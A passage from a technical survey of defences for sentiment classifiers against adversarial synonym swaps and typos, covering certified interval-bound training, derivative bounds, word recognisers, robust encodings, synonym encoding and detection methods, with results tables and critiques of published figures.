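ASCC also works on BERT, but with a larger loss of clean accuracy, which fell from 92.2% to 77.5%. Accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%.

Much of the protection seems to come from the word vectors. Dong and colleagues took the vectors from an ASCC model, froze them and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. It scored 73.4% under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with frozen GloVe vectors. ASCC probably moves the vectors of synonyms closer together, so that a swap changes the input less.

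DNE and ASCC rely on a search, which can miss a harmful combination of swaps that an attacker later finds. The box performs worse in the table, but it makes a proof of robustness possible.

### Carrying bounds through the network

Interval bound propagation computes a limit that the model's error cannot exceed, whatever synonyms the attacker chooses. Two papers from September 2019 brought it from image recognition to text classification: *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* by Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* by Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019). In the version that Jia and colleagues use, it works as follows:

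1. For each word in the review, find the lowest and highest value of every coordinate among the vectors of the word and its synonyms. These values define the box.
2. For each number that the first layer computes, work out the lowest and highest value it can take for any point in the boxes.
3. Do the same for the next layer, starting from the bounds just computed, and continue to the final score.
4. Certify the review if even the worst value of the final score gives the correct label.

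A linear layer multiplies its inputs $x$ by fixed weights $a$ and adds a constant $b$. If $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper bounds on the inputs, the output lies within

$$a^{\top}\,\frac{l+u}{2} + b \;\pm\; |a|^{\top}\,\frac{u-l}{2}.$$

The first part is the output at the centre of the box, and the second is the furthest the output can move from there. Most activation functions, which networks apply between linear layers, never decrease as their input grows, so applying them to both bounds gives the new bounds.

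Suppose training has changed the invented classifier's weights from 3 and 4 to 4 and −1, and "terrible" has two synonyms.

| Point | Vector | Score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | (−0.6, −0.1) | −2.3 | 9% |
| "awful" | (−0.5, −0.3) | −1.7 | 15% |
| "horrific" | (−0.2, 0.2) | −1.0 | 27% |
| Worst corner of the box | (−0.2, −0.3) | −0.5 | 38% |

The first coordinate runs from −0.6 to −0.2 and the second from −0.3 to 0.2. The centre of the box is $(-0.4, -0.05)$, where the score is $4(-0.4) - (-0.05) = -1.55$. The score can move by at most $4(0.2) + 1(0.25) = 1.05$ in either direction, so it lies between −2.6 and −0.5. Even at −0.5 the label is "negative", so the classifier is provably robust to these swaps.

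No word lies at the worst corner, and the worst real word, "horrific", reaches only −1.0. Because the box contains points that match no real word, a review can fail the test even though no attack on it would succeed. The share of reviews that pass with the correct label, called the certified accuracy, is therefore a lower limit on the share that withstand every allowed swap. Accuracy under an attack that uses the same synonyms is an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed more often.

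An ordinary network almost never passes, since nothing in its training keeps the bounds narrow. Certified training therefore minimises a mixture of two errors:

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(x,y) + \kappa\, L_{\text{worst}}(x,y),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary error, $L_{\text{worst}}$ is the error at the worst end of the bounds, and $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1. Jia and colleagues raised it to 0.8 on IMDB. They also started with tiny boxes and gradually enlarged them, which gave the CNN about 5 points more certified accuracy than using full-size boxes from the start. Transforming the GloVe vectors before drawing the boxes mattered even more. With boxes around the original GloVe vectors, no CNN got above 52.2% certified accuracy on the development reviews.

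### Certified training on film reviews

A typical IMDB review has about $10^{31}$ versions under the synonym lists that Jia and colleagues use, too many to check one by one. They compared certified training with normal training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly altered versions of each training review. The table shows percentage accuracy on 1,000 test reviews. The bag-of-words model averages the word vectors and ignores word order.

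| Training | Measure | Bag of words | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Under genetic attack | 9.6 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| | Certified | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Augmented | Under genetic attack | 34.6 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| | Certified | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Certified | Under genetic attack | 70.5 | 75.0 | 64.7 |
| | Certified | 68.9 | 74.2 | 63.0 |

For the CNN with certified training, the share of reviews that withstand every allowed swap is between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a stronger attack with the same synonyms could lower its accuracy by at most another 0.8 points. For the CNN with augmentation, the share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

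Certified training recovered about 83% of the accuracy that the CNN lost to the genetic attack, compared with 34% for augmentation, but it lowered the CNN's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. The CNN underfit, labelling only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and a wider or deeper network did no better. Training took two to four times as long as usual. Checking 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over 3 hours on the same reviews.

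Huang and colleagues tested short sentences from SST, where they could check some of their results exactly. Their attacker could change at most three words or three characters, and could replace a character only with one from a neighbouring key on the keyboard. A box around every word would allow all the words to change at once, so they used a tighter region. They listed every version of the sentence with a single change, tripled each version's distance from the original, and took the convex hull of these points and the original. This region contains every sentence with three changes, because adding three changes gives the same point as averaging those changes after tripling them.

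Because so few changes were allowed, they could also run the model on every permitted version of a sentence, up to 1.4 million versions for typos. The table compares these exact results with those of HotFlip, the gradient-based attack. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Typos: no attack | Typos: HotFlip | Typos: every version | Synonyms: no attack | Synonyms: HotFlip | Synonyms: every version |
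|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| Augmented | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 |
| Adversarial, with HotFlip | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| Certified | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

After adversarial training, the full check finds a harmful typo for about two thirds of the sentences that HotFlip failed to flip, so the training can seem to solve the problem of typos if HotFlip is the only test. In one of the paper's examples, changing "seen" to "sern" in a complaint about having seen something a million times turns the label from negative to positive. On the full check, certified training recovered 90% of the accuracy lost to typos, compared with 22% for adversarial training.

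For synonyms, the difference was much smaller, at 45% compared with 32%. Certified training also lowered clean accuracy by 3 points there, more than its 2-point lead over adversarial training in the full check. With at most 5,136 versions per sentence, the attacker had far fewer options, so a search was less likely to miss the harmful ones.

### Why the bounds loosen in deep models

Each layer's bounds give a separate range for each number and don't record how the numbers depend on each other. Suppose that a network's first layer computes $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$ from the vector in the earlier example, and that its second layer adds the two. The result is $2x_1$, which lies between −1.2 and −0.4 for every point in the box, so the label is always "negative".

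Interval bounds do not capture this. They place $h_1$ between −0.9 and 0.0 and $h_2$ between −0.8 and 0.1, so they place the sum between −1.7 and 0.1. Because the upper limit is positive, they give no certificate. The sum cannot reach 0.1, because $x_2$ would have to be 0.2 in one of $h_1$ and $h_2$ and −0.3 in the other at the same time.

Each later layer starts with bounds that are already too wide and can widen them further. The bounds widen more where a network multiplies two uncertain numbers, as LSTMs do, and as BERT does when it computes how much each word should influence the others. Jia and colleagues suggest this widening may be why their LSTM did worse than their CNN, since an LSTM repeats its computation for every word. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried the method on BERT and got no usable result, because the bounds grow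 exponentially with depth. Guarantees based on random sampling avoid this problem because they need only the model's outputs.

### Bounding derivatives

Two recent methods limit how fast the output can change instead of enclosing the synonyms in a box. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, a paper from July 2025, introduce the Growth Bound Matrix (GBM). Each entry $M_{ij}$ is at least as large as the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$, ignoring signs, at every possible input. If a swap changes the input by $\delta$, then

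$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

In the one-layer example, the entries are 4 and 1. Replacing "terrible" with "horrific" changes the coordinates by 0.4 and 0.3, so the score can rise by at most $4(0.4) + 0.3 = 1.9$. It starts at −2.3 and stays below zero, so the label cannot change. (The actual rise is 1.3.)

Training adds the sum of the matrix's entries to the model's error, so the model learns to react less to any change in its input. This needs no list of synonyms. Bouri and Saoud derive the matrix for CNNs, LSTMs and S4, a newer type of network that also processes text word by word. For a BiLSTM, one pass through the IMDB training data took 25 seconds, compared with almost 5 minutes with interval bounds.

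*S-GBT*, from June 2026, also bounds the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the first derivatives change. It covers CNNs and BiLSTMs. Its inequality adds a term to the right-hand side:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|,$$

where $T_{ijk}$ bounds the second derivatives. The paper says that this yields tighter guarantees, but the extra term is never negative. For the same matrix $M$, the new limit is therefore never tighter than the old one. Any benefit must come from training, which favours smoother models.

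The table gives the published IMDB results as percentages. The *S-GBT* figures under attack cover only reviews that the model labelled correctly before the attack, so an extra row gives them as percentages of all reviews.

| Model | Defence | No attack | PWWS | Genetic attack | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | None | 89.7 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| | Interval bounds | 81.7 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
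| | GBM | 90.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 84.3 |
| | S-GBT, as published | 79.4 | 80.3 | 83.0 | 92.3 |
| | S-GBT, share of all reviews | 79.4 | 64 | 66 | 73 |
| BiLSTM | None | 89.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| | Interval bounds | 77.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| | GBM | 89.6 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 84.3 |
| | S-GBT, as published | 88.4 | 86.1 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| | S-GBT, share of all reviews | 88.4 | 76 | 76 | 82 |

It is unclear whether the GBM figures need the same conversion. They are identical to those in the 2025 paper, where Bouri and Saoud describe the attacked reviews as a random sample and don't mention leaving out those the model got wrong. If the GBM figures already cover all reviews, S-GBT is behind GBM in all six comparisons, although two of the gaps for the BiLSTM are within sampling error.

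Neither paper reports a certified accuracy in the sense used by Jia and colleagues. Bouri and Saoud call 84.3% on IMDB "certified robust accuracy", but this is the accuracy under PSO, and another attack could succeed where PSO fails. The 90.7% that *S-GBT* calls certified, for questions from Yahoo! Answers, is also a result under PSO. A certified accuracy would require applying the inequality to each review and counting how many labels it guarantees. This would take more work for the BiLSTM, because *S-GBT* bounds only the last step in each direction, and a swap elsewhere in the review affects that step through the network's memory.

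Bouri and Saoud also report that BERT with GBM has 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler and 92.1% on clean text, which would be close to full recovery. But they derive no matrix for BERT's own layers, so the inequality doesn't cover the whole model. With the same penalty, S4 reached only 52.6% under TextFooler, and it is unclear why BERT should do so much better.

### What a guarantee assumes

The argument that a certified review is safe has four premises:

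1. The attacker only replaces words, and takes every replacement from the defender's synonym lists.
2. Every text that these replacements can produce keeps the original sentiment.
3. The computed bounds cover all of these texts.
4. The model labels the original review correctly.

If all four are true, no attack can make the model mislabel the review. The bounds follow from arithmetic, and certified accuracy counts only reviews that the model labels correctly, so the doubts are about the synonym lists.

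Attackers don't have to use the defender's lists. Nearly half of the 50,000 words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary have no listed synonym, so the certificate holds only if the attacker leaves them unchanged. Words outside this vocabulary have no listed synonyms either. A model could get a high certified accuracy by relying on such words, so Jia and colleagues remove them from every review. The guarantee also doesn't cover misspellings, insertions or deletions.

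Even a small departure from the synonym lists can lower accuracy. The certified accuracy of 74.2% covers only synonyms that a language model accepts in their context. When Zhou and colleagues dropped this filter from the genetic attack, the accuracy of a CNN with certified training fell from 75.0% to 70.9%. In Dong and colleagues' tests, PWWS without the filter reduced the accuracy of another CNN with certified training to 69.5%. Both results are below the certified figure, although the models were trained separately. They don't contradict the proof, because it doesn't cover the extra words.

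The loss in these tests is modest, probably because certified training used the unfiltered lists. Defences without a proof can lose far more against an attacker with different synonyms. Bouri and Saoud list BERT's scores under TextFooler as 28.0% with DNE and 19.4% with ASCC. However, the CNN with interval bounds in the table above did equally well under three attacks that each normally take synonyms from a different source. The protection may extend beyond the defender's lists, or the experiment may have restricted all three attacks to similar words.

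Longer lists would cover more attackers, but would make it less likely that every replacement keeps the sentiment. The lists already contain doubtful entries. In the altered reviews that Jia and colleagues print, "worst" becomes "toughest" and "incredible" becomes "unthinkable". A model that must give the same label after every such swap has to ignore real differences in opinion, which may explain part of the fall in clean accuracy.

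Jia and colleagues also considered treating a word, its synonyms, their synonyms and so on as one word. This would have put 19,122 words into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". DNE stops at synonyms of synonyms. In one comparison on IMDB, Zhou and colleagues raised the weight of these more distant synonyms from 2% to 50% of that of direct synonyms. Accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 75.6% to 78.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.6%.

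## Mapping misspellings and synonyms to one form before classification

Treating every chain of linked synonyms as one word would put "good" and "terrible" in the same group, as Jia and colleagues found. Smaller groups are workable, and they make robustness much easier to prove than interval bounds do. Suppose an encoder $E$ replaces each word with a standard form, and the classifier $f$ receives only encoded text. If an attacker turns a review $x$ into $x'$ and the two have the same encoding, then

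$$E(x') = E(x) \;\Rightarrow\; f(E(x')) = f(E(x)).$$

If "awful" and "horrific" both become "terrible" before classification, swapping one for the other does not change the prediction, whichever network is used. The classifier needs no changes beyond ordinary training on reviews mapped in the same way.

The encoder has to map all of an attacker's variants of a word to the same form without merging words that express different opinions. Covering more attacks means losing more distinctions between words, as with the synonym lists for certified training.

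### Recognising misspelled words

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a word recogniser in front of the classifier. For each word in the sentence, the recogniser, a BiLSTM, outputs the correctly spelled word that the writer probably meant. It builds on an earlier "semi-character" network, which represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and counts of the letters in between, ignoring their order. With 66 possible characters, this takes $3 \times 66 = 198$ numbers per word.

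The recogniser represents "beautiful" and "beuatiful" identically, because both start with b, end with l and have a, e, f, i, t and two u's in between. Swapping inner letters therefore makes no difference. A missing, extra or mistyped letter changes the representation, so the recogniser must work out the word from the remaining letters and the surrounding words. It learns this from film reviews in which the researchers misspelled words at random. The training needs no sentiment labels, and one recogniser can serve several classifiers.

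The design assumes the attacker leaves the first and last letters alone. Psychologists have found that people can still read words with jumbled inner letters if the outer ones stay in place. Pruthi and colleagues also don't let the attacker change very common function words or words shorter than four letters.

The recogniser knows only 10,000 words and outputs "unknown" for everything else. The researchers tried three ways of handling these cases:

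- **Pass-through** leaves the word as the attacker wrote it.
- **Neutral word** replaces it with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- **Background model** hands it to a second recogniser, which knows about 78,000 words from IMDB reviews.

The defences were tested on BERT with sentences from SST. The attacker tries every permitted one-character change until the label flips, so the one-character results cover the worst case. For two changes, it keeps the most harmful first change and then tries every permitted second change. All figures in the table are percentages. The word error rate is the share of words that a corrector gets wrong when nearly every longer word is misspelled.

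| Defence | Word error rate | No attack | One character | Two characters | Share recovered, one character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 | – |
| Augmentation with random typos | – | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 | −11 |
| Retraining on harmful typos | – | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 | 3 |
| Ordinary spell checker | 11.2 | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 48 |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 10.2 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 | 50 |
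| Recogniser, background model | 6.9 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 61 |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 10.6 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 66 |

Altering a single character halved BERT's accuracy, and the best recogniser recovered two thirds of the loss. The altered sentences are fair adversarial examples because, in a small check, human readers identified the original sentiment in 48 of 50 of them, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered sentences.

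The ordinary spell checker, the open-source After the Deadline, recovered nearly half of the loss without any training on film reviews. It did slightly better than the recogniser on neighbouring-key typos and clearly worse on missing letters. Augmentation and retraining helped little or made things worse, because the models didn't generalise to misspellings of new words.

### Why the most accurate recogniser is not the most robust

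The background model makes far fewer mistakes than the neutral-word version, yet it protects BERT slightly less. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by how many different inputs the attacker can produce. They call this the recogniser's sensitivity:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#\big\{V(W(s'_1)), \dots, V(W(s'_n))\big\}}{n}\right].$$

Here $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$ are the altered versions of a sentence $s$, $W$ is the recogniser, $V$ turns its output into the classifier's input, and $\#$ counts the different results. The word "downbeat" has six inner letters that an attacker could drop. If the recogniser returns "downbeat" for five of the misspellings and "a" for the sixth, the six misspellings produce two different classifier inputs, a sensitivity of 33%.

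For a classifier like BERT, the measured sensitivity was 30.3% with pass-through, 14.7% with the background model and 11.3% with the neutral word. The background model predicts a word where the neutral-word version inserts the neutral word. Its wrong predictions differ from one misspelling to the next, and each gives the attacker another chance to flip the label.

The same effect explains why BERT was easier to fool than an older network. Under the one-character attack, the accuracy of a BiLSTM with a fixed vocabulary fell from 79.2% to 58.6%, a much smaller loss than BERT's. The BiLSTM treats nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, while BERT splits each one into a different series of word pieces.

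### Clusters of words that share typos

Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser reduces the number of inputs an attacker can produce but gives no guarantee. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) groups words that could be mistaken for each other and gives each group one code, instead of trying to find the intended word.

The attacker may make one typo in each word but must leave the first and last letters in place. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions under this rule, and an average SST-2 sentence has about $10^{97}$. The encoder assigns a code to each of the 100,000 most frequent English words in its source collection. A typo can turn both "at" and "aunt" into "aut", so the encoder can fully protect both words only if it gives them the same code.

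The simplest rule joins all words that share a typo, then all words that share a typo with those, and so on. This makes the encoding very stable but puts "at" and "about" in the same cluster, even though they have no typo in common. A second version balances two scores. The first is stability:

$$\mathrm{Stab} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)|,$$

where $\rho(w)$ is the frequency of word $w$ and $|B(w)|$ is the number of different codes that its typos can receive. The second is fidelity, which measures how well the codes keep words apart:

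$$\mathrm{Fid} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w - \mu_{c(w)} \rVert^2.$$

Each word has a vector $v_w$ with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, and $\mu_{c(w)}$ is the frequency-weighted average of the vectors in its cluster. For a cluster of two words with frequencies $p$ and $q$, the lost fidelity works out as

$$p\cdot\frac{2q^2}{(p+q)^2} + q\cdot\frac{2p^2}{(p+q)^2} = \frac{2pq}{p+q}.$$

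Merging two words that each make up 0.1% of all text carries a penalty of 0.001. If one of them is a hundred times rarer, the penalty is about 50 times smaller. The method therefore tends to merge rare words into common ones and keep common words apart. It starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly makes the merger that most improves a weighted sum of the two scores, until no merger improves that sum. Any typo outside the vocabulary gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from.

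The code is the most frequent word in the cluster, so BERT can train on encoded sentences as usual. For 66% of SST-2 sentences, all possible typos lead to one encoding. Most other sentences have only a few possible encodings, so Jones and colleagues can run the classifier on all of them and get exact results, whereas interval bounds give only a lower limit. The table shows BERT's accuracy on SST-2 in per cent. The search tries only a few typos per word.

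| Defence | No attack | Search for harmful typos | Every permitted typo | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 8.7 | – | – |
| Augmentation with random typos | 92.2 | 17.1 | – | 10 |
| Word recogniser, neutral word | 89.6 | 53.2 | – | 52 |
| Clusters, all linked words merged | 80.6 | 80.3 | 80.1 | 84 |
| Clusters, balanced | 83.1 | 82.1 | 80.7 | 85 |

The balanced clusters protect almost every sentence that BERT can still classify correctly after encoding, but they lower clean accuracy by nearly 11 points. The recogniser keeps most of the clean accuracy but loses far more accuracy under attack, even though the attack search is weak. On these figures, the clusters give higher overall accuracy once about a fifth of reviews are attacked.

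### The Synonym Encoding Method

The Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) applies the same idea to synonyms. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, measure closeness in meaning with the same kind of adjusted word vectors as Alzantot and colleagues' attack. The encoder goes through the vocabulary as follows:

1. Sort all words by frequency, with the most common first.
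2. Take the next word. If it already has a code, skip it.
3. List its synonyms, meaning up to 10 of the nearest words within a distance of 0.5.
4. If any of these synonyms has a code, give the word the code of the nearest one that does. Otherwise, the word becomes its own code.
5. Give the same code to all of its synonyms that have none yet, then return to step 2.

Developers then replace every word in the training reviews with its code and train the classifier in the usual way. They make the same replacements in each new review before passing it to the classifier.

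The table shows percentage accuracy on IMDB, without and with SEM. Greedy search is an attack that repeatedly makes whichever synonym swap most lowers the true label's score.

| Model | No attack | Greedy search | PWWS | Genetic attack | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.7 → 86.8 | 13.3 → 66.4 | 4.4 → 71.1 | 7.1 → 71.8 | 70–79 |
| LSTM | 87.3 → 86.8 | 8.3 → 72.2 | 2.2 → 77.3 | 2.6 → 77.0 | 81–88 |
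| BiLSTM | 88.2 → 87.6 | 7.9 → 73.1 | 1.8 → 76.1 | 1.8 → 71.6 | 81–86 |
| BERT | 92.3 → 89.5 | 24.5 → 89.3 | 40.7 → 89.3 | 40.7 → 89.3 | 94–96 |

SEM does well here for such a simple method. In the same test, a CNN trained with interval bounds had similar accuracy under attack (71.5% to 72.5%) but only 78.6% on clean reviews.

Wang and colleagues attacked each model on only 200 reviews, so each figure for the CNN could be off by about six points either way. They chose reviews that the model labelled correctly before the attack, but they seem to have converted at least some of the IMDB figures to shares of all reviews. For example, the undefended CNN's 13.3%, 4.4% and 7.1% can't be shares of 200 reviews, but they match 15%, 5% and 8% of its clean accuracy.

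The BERT row is harder to explain. The encoder doesn't depend on the classifier, so the same swaps should get past it for every classifier. Yet the CNN loses 15 to 20 points, while BERT loses only 0.2 and has the same result under three different attacks. BERT may be more robust to the few swaps that get through, but undefended BERT is quite vulnerable to these attacks.

*S-GBT* retested SEM and reported lower figures. On IMDB, under PWWS, the genetic attack and PSO, a CNN with SEM scored 61.5% to 63.5%, and a BiLSTM with SEM scored 61.9% to 63.7%. SEM recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy on the published figures, or about 60% when they are converted to shares of all reviews, as in the previous section.

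### Words that should stay apart

A misspelling can be a real word. On a standard English keyboard, "o" is next to "i", so a small slip can turn "I loved this film" into "I lived this film". A spell checker that looks up each word in a dictionary does not flag the error. The word recogniser receives the same letters as it would for an intended "lived", so only the neighbouring words can suggest that the writer meant something else.

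If the encoder merges all linked words, "loved" and "lived" share a code because both can turn into "lved". The attack then fails, but the classifier can't distinguish "loved", which expresses an opinion, from "lived", which doesn't. Balanced clusters may keep two such common words apart, but then the attack succeeds. The fidelity score doesn't help with this choice because it depends only on word frequency, not on whether the words express an opinion.

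When synonyms form a chain, SEM can give the same code to two words that are not synonyms by its own measure. Suppose that "fine", "good", "great" and "superb" lie in a row, with a distance of 0.4 between neighbours and more than 0.5 between all other pairs. If "good" is the most frequent, SEM encodes it first, as itself, and gives "fine" and "great" the same code. When SEM reaches "superb", the nearest word with a code is "great", so it encodes "superb" as "good" too. The classifier then receives the same input for "the acting is fine" and "the acting is superb".

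A different order would cause the opposite problem. If "fine" and "superb" came first, "good" would get the code "fine" and "great" the code "superb". An attacker could then change the encoded text by replacing "good" with "great", although these words are as close as any other neighbours in the chain. Such splits between synonyms probably explain much of the CNN's loss in Wang and colleagues' test, because the attacks and the encoder took their synonyms from the same vectors. If every pair of synonyms had shared a code, accuracy under attack would have equalled clean accuracy.

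Sorting words by frequency makes boundaries between common words less likely. With a random order, SEM was much less robust, though still better than retraining on adversarial examples. For the CNN and the two LSTMs, sorting only the 5,000 most common words was enough to make SEM robust.

### The price of stability

An encoding's effect on clean accuracy depends on which words it merges. SEM lowered clean accuracy on IMDB by 0.5 to 2.8 points, while the typo clusters lowered it on SST-2 by 11 to 13 points. Most synonyms express a similar opinion, so a sentiment classifier loses little when they share a code, whereas words that share a typo usually have unrelated meanings.

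The defence reduces accuracy even less if the attacker may only rearrange the inner letters of each word. The encoder then needs to merge only words that have the same outer letters and the same set of inner letters, and English has few such words. With this defence, Jones and colleagues' BERT scored 93.2% on SST-2 with or without an attack, while the undefended model scored 93.8% without an attack and 28.1% under attack.

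Wang and colleagues acknowledge that merging synonyms could erase fine distinctions. To check how much this matters, they replaced 10% of the words in news stories with arbitrary words from the dictionary, and a CNN's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. This is weak evidence about short reviews, because a news story contains many words that indicate its topic, and a classifier can still identify the topic without some of them.

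The small loss of accuracy on IMDB is better evidence, but it was measured on strongly positive and strongly negative reviews with only two possible labels. Replacing "superb" with "good" rarely changes the predicted label of such a review. With the five labels of SST-5, the same replacement could easily turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

Making the groups larger eventually lowers accuracy under attack as well. For SEM, this accuracy peaked at a distance of 0.5 and then fell, which Wang and colleagues attribute to words losing too much of their original meaning. Jones and colleagues found a similar peak when they varied the weight of fidelity against stability. Beyond a certain point, the classifier misclassifies so many encoded reviews that protecting the rest no longer makes up for the errors.

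### Changes outside the groups

An attacker can also make changes that the encoder was not built for. A synonym from another source may have a different code in SEM, or none of the codes around the original word. In the *S-GBT* retest, PWWS and PSO, which normally draw on other sources, were not clearly more damaging than the genetic attack. But as with interval bounds, the experiment may have limited all three attacks to similar words.

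The evidence is much clearer for misspellings. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack called Charmer. It puts a space at each position in the text to find the 20 positions that matter most, tries every character there, and keeps the most harmful change. It repeats this up to 10 times. The researchers first made Charmer obey the limits that the two spelling defences assume, then lifted the limits one at a time. The table gives the attack success rate on SST-2 in per cent.

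| Limit lifted | Word recogniser | Robust Encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 1.0 |
| No changes to words under four letters | 74.6 | 1.0 |
| No second change to the same word | 74.1 | 5.5 |
| No change to the last letter | 93.9 | 71.7 |
| No change to the first letter | 98.6 | 88.9 |
| Only lower-case English letters | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| All of them | 100 | 100 |

With all limits lifted, Charmer needed an average of 1.28 character changes to get past the recogniser, fewer than the 1.47 it needed against an undefended BERT.

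Lifting only the limit to lower-case letters defeated both defences almost completely. The likely reason is that both treat everything between two spaces as one word, so they read "deligh tful" as two unfamiliar words. Supporters of these defences could object that the limits keep the text readable. This is fair for some rows of the table, since changing a first letter can turn "dull" into "full", which may change the opinion itself. It hardly applies to the lower-case limit, because a space or hyphen inside "delightful" leaves the word easy to read and its outer letters intact.

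A rule that rejoins split words would not stop other tricks. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) found in *BERT-Defense* that a standard spell checker and Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser both did poorly on similar-looking characters, phonetic spellings and missing spaces.

Training on misspellings helped more in the Charmer experiments than in the earlier ones by Pruthi and colleagues. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on the most harmful single change that Charmer could find at each step, with no limits on position or character. The success rate of one-character attacks fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.2%. The training recovered about 61% of the accuracy lost to the attack, close to what the recogniser achieved against a much more restricted attacker. However, the model was trained and tested against the same attack, Charmer.

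Adversarial training on word swaps did not help against misspellings. Charmer's success rate with one-character changes was 67.3% against the trained model, slightly higher than against the undefended model. The trained model's accuracy on clean text was only 80.9%.

### Spelling correction on current models

Recent large language models handle ordinary typos in sentiment analysis well without a corrector. *FLUKE* (2025), a set of robustness tests, reports an "unrobustness" of 0% under spelling changes for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, compared with 4% for BERT and 6% for Claude 3.5. The error margins suggest that each model was tested on about 100 texts, so the true rate for a model scoring 0% could be around 3%. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) finds that typos harm simple classification less than multi-step reasoning tasks.

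Where typos do cause errors, correcting them has not helped reliably. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misspelled 10% of the words in yes/no reading questions and school mathematics problems. Across four such tasks, neighbouring-key typos lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5%, and from 90.5% to 75.8% when the model reasoned at length before answering.

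In one test, a spell checker corrected text before it reached a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. On reading questions, where typos had lowered accuracy from 83% to 73%, the spell checker gained three correct answers in 100 when the typos were keyboard slips and lost one when they were letter swaps. On mathematics problems, it gained two after keyboard slips and lost four after letter swaps. With so few questions, these differences could all be chance, but there is no sign of a large benefit.

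A more elaborate corrector found most of the misspelled words and restored the original in 67% to 70% of cases, but did not significantly improve accuracy on any model or task. Zhu and colleagues think that confident wrong corrections do more harm than the typos. A wrong dictionary word changes the meaning without looking unusual to the model, as a misspelling would. In mathematics, many of the worst typos are in numbers, and no corrector can tell which number the writer intended. Sentiment rarely depends on a number, so correction may work better in sentiment analysis.

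Zhu and colleagues also placed their typos at random. Charmer's deliberately chosen typos flipped the label of 95.5% of SST-2 sentences for Llama 2, a 2023 model, with an average of 2.6 changed characters. It is still unclear how much such an attack would damage the sentiment labels of the strongest 2026 models, and whether a corrector would repair that damage.

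## Detecting altered words and replacing them

Synonym encoding rewrites every review, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. A more selective defence changes only the suspicious words, in two steps. The first step, detection, checks whether an attacker has altered a text or a word in it. The second, correction, restores the text's correct label, usually by replacing the suspicious words and running the classifier again. Many papers report results only for detection.

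### Why a flag restores nothing by itself

Suppose an attacker alters 100 reviews and the classifier still labels 10 of them correctly. A detector flags 85 of the other 90, but accuracy under attack is still 10% because flagging a review doesn't correct its label. If the operator discards the flagged reviews, 15 remain, including the 10 with correct labels. Accuracy among the remaining reviews is then 67%, even though no labels have been corrected.

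Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, call this the core limitation of detection. If a detector catches a share $d$ of the successful attacks and a corrector restores the right label in a share $c$ of those, the two together recover

$$R \approx d \times c,$$

minus whatever the corrector spoils on clean text. With $d$ at 90% and $c$ at 70%, the defence recovers 63% of the lost accuracy. Without a corrector, $c$ is zero.

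With only two labels, the defender can flip the label of a flagged review instead of replacing the altered words. If an attack has succeeded and the classifier's label is "positive", the right label must be "negative". But flipping also turns nearly every false alarm into an error. If a detector flagged 10% of clean reviews, flipping their labels would cut clean accuracy from 94% to about 85%. Flipping doesn't work with the five labels of SST-5, because a flag doesn't show which of the other four labels is right.

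### DISP

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, built DISP to handle both steps without retraining the classifier:

1. A discriminator, which is a BERT model with a small extra layer, estimates from the context whether someone has altered each word.
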